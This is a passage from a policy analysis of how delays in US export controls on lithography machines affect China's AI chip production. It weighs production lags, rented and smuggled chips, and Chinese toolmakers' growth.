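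JP Morgan estimates that making and packaging an Ascend processor takes about another eight months. That brings the total to 14 months, not counting the time to install the processor in a data centre.

| Date | Effect of a delay from January to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | The extra machines arrive |
| July to December 2027 | They enter production |
| March 2028 | The first extra processors leave the packaging plant |
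| September 2028 | Extra output reaches its full rate |
| December 2030 | Total gain of 230,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents |

The last row assumes that fabs use the machines as they use their existing ones, that every extra advanced wafer goes to AI, and that there is enough memory and packaging capacity to match. It also assumes that someone services the machines, which AEI says need specialist maintenance about every six months.

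Because of this lag, China's current chip output is poor evidence of whether recent delays have mattered. Processors finished in December 2026 were made on machines that arrived by about October 2025, and machines delivered since then have not yet added to output.

The lag also weakens the argument that lithography does not matter while memory is short. Machines delivered in early 2027 would reach full output in late 2028, and by then Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei to be shifting from memory to processor performance. Huawei plans to improve performance mainly with larger dies or more dies per package, and both require more wafers for the same number of chips. The machines could therefore be useful by late 2028 even if they would have added nothing in 2026.

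By then, each added H100-equivalent will matter less relative to the competition. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to outperform Huawei's by about 17.5 times on paper in 2027, up from less than 7 times in 2026. China would still have the extra output, but it would be a shrinking fraction of what Nvidia sells.

### Machines that stay in China

Nick Brown, a former export-control official who co-founded CTS and co-wrote its report, argues that delay is harmful because it gives up leverage. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Brown compares the sources of China's computing power by how much control the United States keeps over each. The United States can cut off access to rented chips at any time. It can't control a chip after export, but it can still control whether more are exported. It has very little control over chips that China makes with its own supply chain.

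Brown estimates that even if China moved every immersion machine it now owns to advanced fabs and made only AI chips, its production would be about a tenth of America's through 2035. If it kept importing 90 machines a year, it might approach parity within ten years. Both scenarios assume that China learns to make the other equipment it needs, such as etching and deposition tools.

These figures support a ban more strongly than they support urgency about any one delay. Six months of imports, or 45 machines, would enlarge the present fleet by 13 percent. If the whole fleet could produce a tenth of American output, those machines would add a little over 1 percent of American output. Ten years of imports would add 900 machines and multiply the fleet by 3.6, which by simple proportion gives about 36 percent of American output, well short of parity. Brown's parity scenario also requires American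 production to taper off while China speeds up and gives priority to AI. The larger effect comes from repeated delays, and since 2022 each gap in the rules has tended to last until the next one began.

Some leverage remains after chipmaking equipment is delivered, because a later government could still restrict parts and servicing, though it could not recover the chips already made.

In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) argues that there is no urgency, because the chips China makes with its present machines will become obsolete while Western companies keep control of the technology. The argument is fair for chips but weaker for machines, since a fab can use the same machine for better designs, as SMIC has done in moving from one process to the next.

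### Rented, licensed and smuggled chips

One argument that equipment delays matter little is that other sources of computing power are much larger. Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. Six months of extra machines, running at full rate, would take about three years to match that if they produced 410,000 H100-equivalents a year, and 13 years if they produced 90,000. Smugglers had brought in roughly 660,000 by the end of 2025, on Epoch's median estimate. BIS could have changed China's supply more by approving the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their overseas data centres than by publishing an equipment rule six months late.

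For the next year or two, China's access to chips clearly matters more than its access to chipmaking equipment. Extra lithography machines cannot add any computing power within 14 months, while a developer can rent a cluster or receive a shipment of H200s and start training almost at once. A government that cares mainly about which models China trains in 2027 should focus on chips.

The comparison changes over a longer period and depends on what happens to the other sources. If BIS refuses most of the licences that data centres with large Chinese customers now need, rented capacity could fall quickly, but the machines would keep working. Chinese developers would also need more domestic chips, which would give fabs a stronger reason to move immersion machines from older products to AI. Past delays in controlling machines would therefore matter more if the controls on chips succeeded.

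Memory may still hold China back in that case. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. ChinaTalk's October 2026 count gives China about a million H100-equivalents of Chinese design and almost another million rented abroad, compared with more than 30 million in the United States. The 90,000 to 410,000 H100-equivalents a year from a six-month delay would therefore matter a good deal to Chinese developers short of chips but would change the balance between the two countries rather little.

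### Whether earlier rules would speed up Chinese toolmakers

Opponents argue that stricter rules create customers for China's own toolmakers. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein in the Hindustan Times. The period covers all the broad American controls, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the whole increase.

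Some of the growth in the domestic share would have happened anyway. Beijing had made domestic equipment a priority years before October 2022, and the share was already 14 percent in 2023 by the estimate McGuire cited to Congress. If the two estimates are comparable, the share grew by at least 2 percentage points a year up to 2023 and by nearly 4 a year afterwards. The faster growth is consistent with the controls having helped, but Chinese toolmakers were also getting better with experience.

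Chinese toolmakers' share of the local market can also rise without any increase in their sales. Suppose Chinese fabs buy 30 units of local equipment and 120 of foreign equipment in one year, which gives local suppliers a 20 percent share. If the fabs buy 30 local units again the next year but only 90 foreign ones, because they stocked up earlier, the local share rises to 25 percent. Sales of lithography machines to China fell as a share of ASML's business in 2026, so this effect may account for part of the latest increase in the local share.

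The evidence that controls mattered is better for particular tools. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* attributes the strong sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools to fabs' response to the controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that China's third state chip fund also gave priority to equipment after the United States tightened its rules. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to good enough, so controls probably caused a substantial part of the growth in their sales. The available figures do not show whether that part was a quarter or three-quarters.

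Lithography is a different case. AI Futures Project puts ASML's share of the market for immersion machines at 98.7 percent, and Chinese fabs prefer ASML's products wherever they can buy them. SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography companies, has sold hardly any of its 90-nanometre machines. The engineer @lithos_graphein argues that continued ASML sales will keep Chinese rivals out of the market permanently. Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's, the engineer says, but cannot get them into advanced fabs. The engineer adds that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese company could gain machine data that is now hidden even from the fabs.

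Events have already weakened the claim that exports block every domestic competitor. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, a state-backed Shanghai company began mass-producing immersion machines while ASML was still selling the NXT:1980i to China. It planned to deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Twenty machines are fewer than China imported from ASML per quarter in 2024 and 2025, and the maker has not disclosed their speed or overlay. But fabs that could still apply to buy from ASML had agreed to take them, presumably because they expected to lose that option.

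Production also starts long after a tool is delivered. CNAS (2025) notes that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable and that chipmakers struggle to introduce new ones. AI Futures Project estimated when China could reach large-scale 7-nanometre production with its own immersion machines if it progressed at ASML's pace. Comparing when each industry began its work gives 2032 to 2038, while matching today's Chinese prototype to a 2007 ASML machine gives 2033 to 2036. Both estimates rely on a single company's history. Chinese engineers can copy known solutions, hire ASML's former staff and use AI, any of which could bring the date forward.

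A rule that comes six months sooner keeps out 45 machines, but it could defeat its purpose if it also led Chinese companies to mass-produce comparable machines sooner. If they eventually make 100 a year, bringing production forward by five and a half months, about as much time as the rule saved, would replace all 45. At 20 a year, production would have to come forward by more than two years. The Chinese machines would still arrive only in the 2030s, while the ASML machines would have been making chips since 2028.

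Six months would probably not make much difference. Chinese fabs and officials have expected tighter rules since 2022, so they have had reason to support local toolmakers whether or not the next rule came on time. Repeatedly delaying a threatened rule gives them the same motive while letting them keep buying foreign machines. The worry that a ban would strengthen Chinese toolmakers is a serious argument against a complete ban, especially on servicing, but a weak reason to announce one and then delay it.

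### Records that would narrow the range

ASML's engineers visit its machines regularly, so the company should know where most of them are and how heavily they are used. A count of the immersion machines on advanced lines, with the number of exposures per wafer, would replace the weakest assumptions in the estimate. Dutch licensing records would show how many machines went to fabs that claimed to make older chips. If a later count found most of those machines still at those fabs, past delays would have added almost nothing to China's AI computing power so far.

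Huawei's inventories would show which input is scarce. If unpackaged processor dies were piling up, memory or packaging would be the limit, and more lithography machines would be adding no computing power. If unused HBM were piling up, the supply of dies would be the limit, and more machines could help. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes such figures, but teardowns of new Ascend chips can show when the dies and memory inside them were made, and so whether Huawei is still using old stock.

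Researchers would need sales data by tool type and customer to measure how the controls affected Chinese toolmakers. If the controls caused the growth, local suppliers should have gained most at listed fabs and in newly restricted types of equipment. Similar gains at fabs that could still buy freely from abroad would suggest that state policy or better products caused the growth. For lithography, the most useful number will be how many production wafers the 20 Chinese machines due in 2027 expose each day once SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT have installed them.
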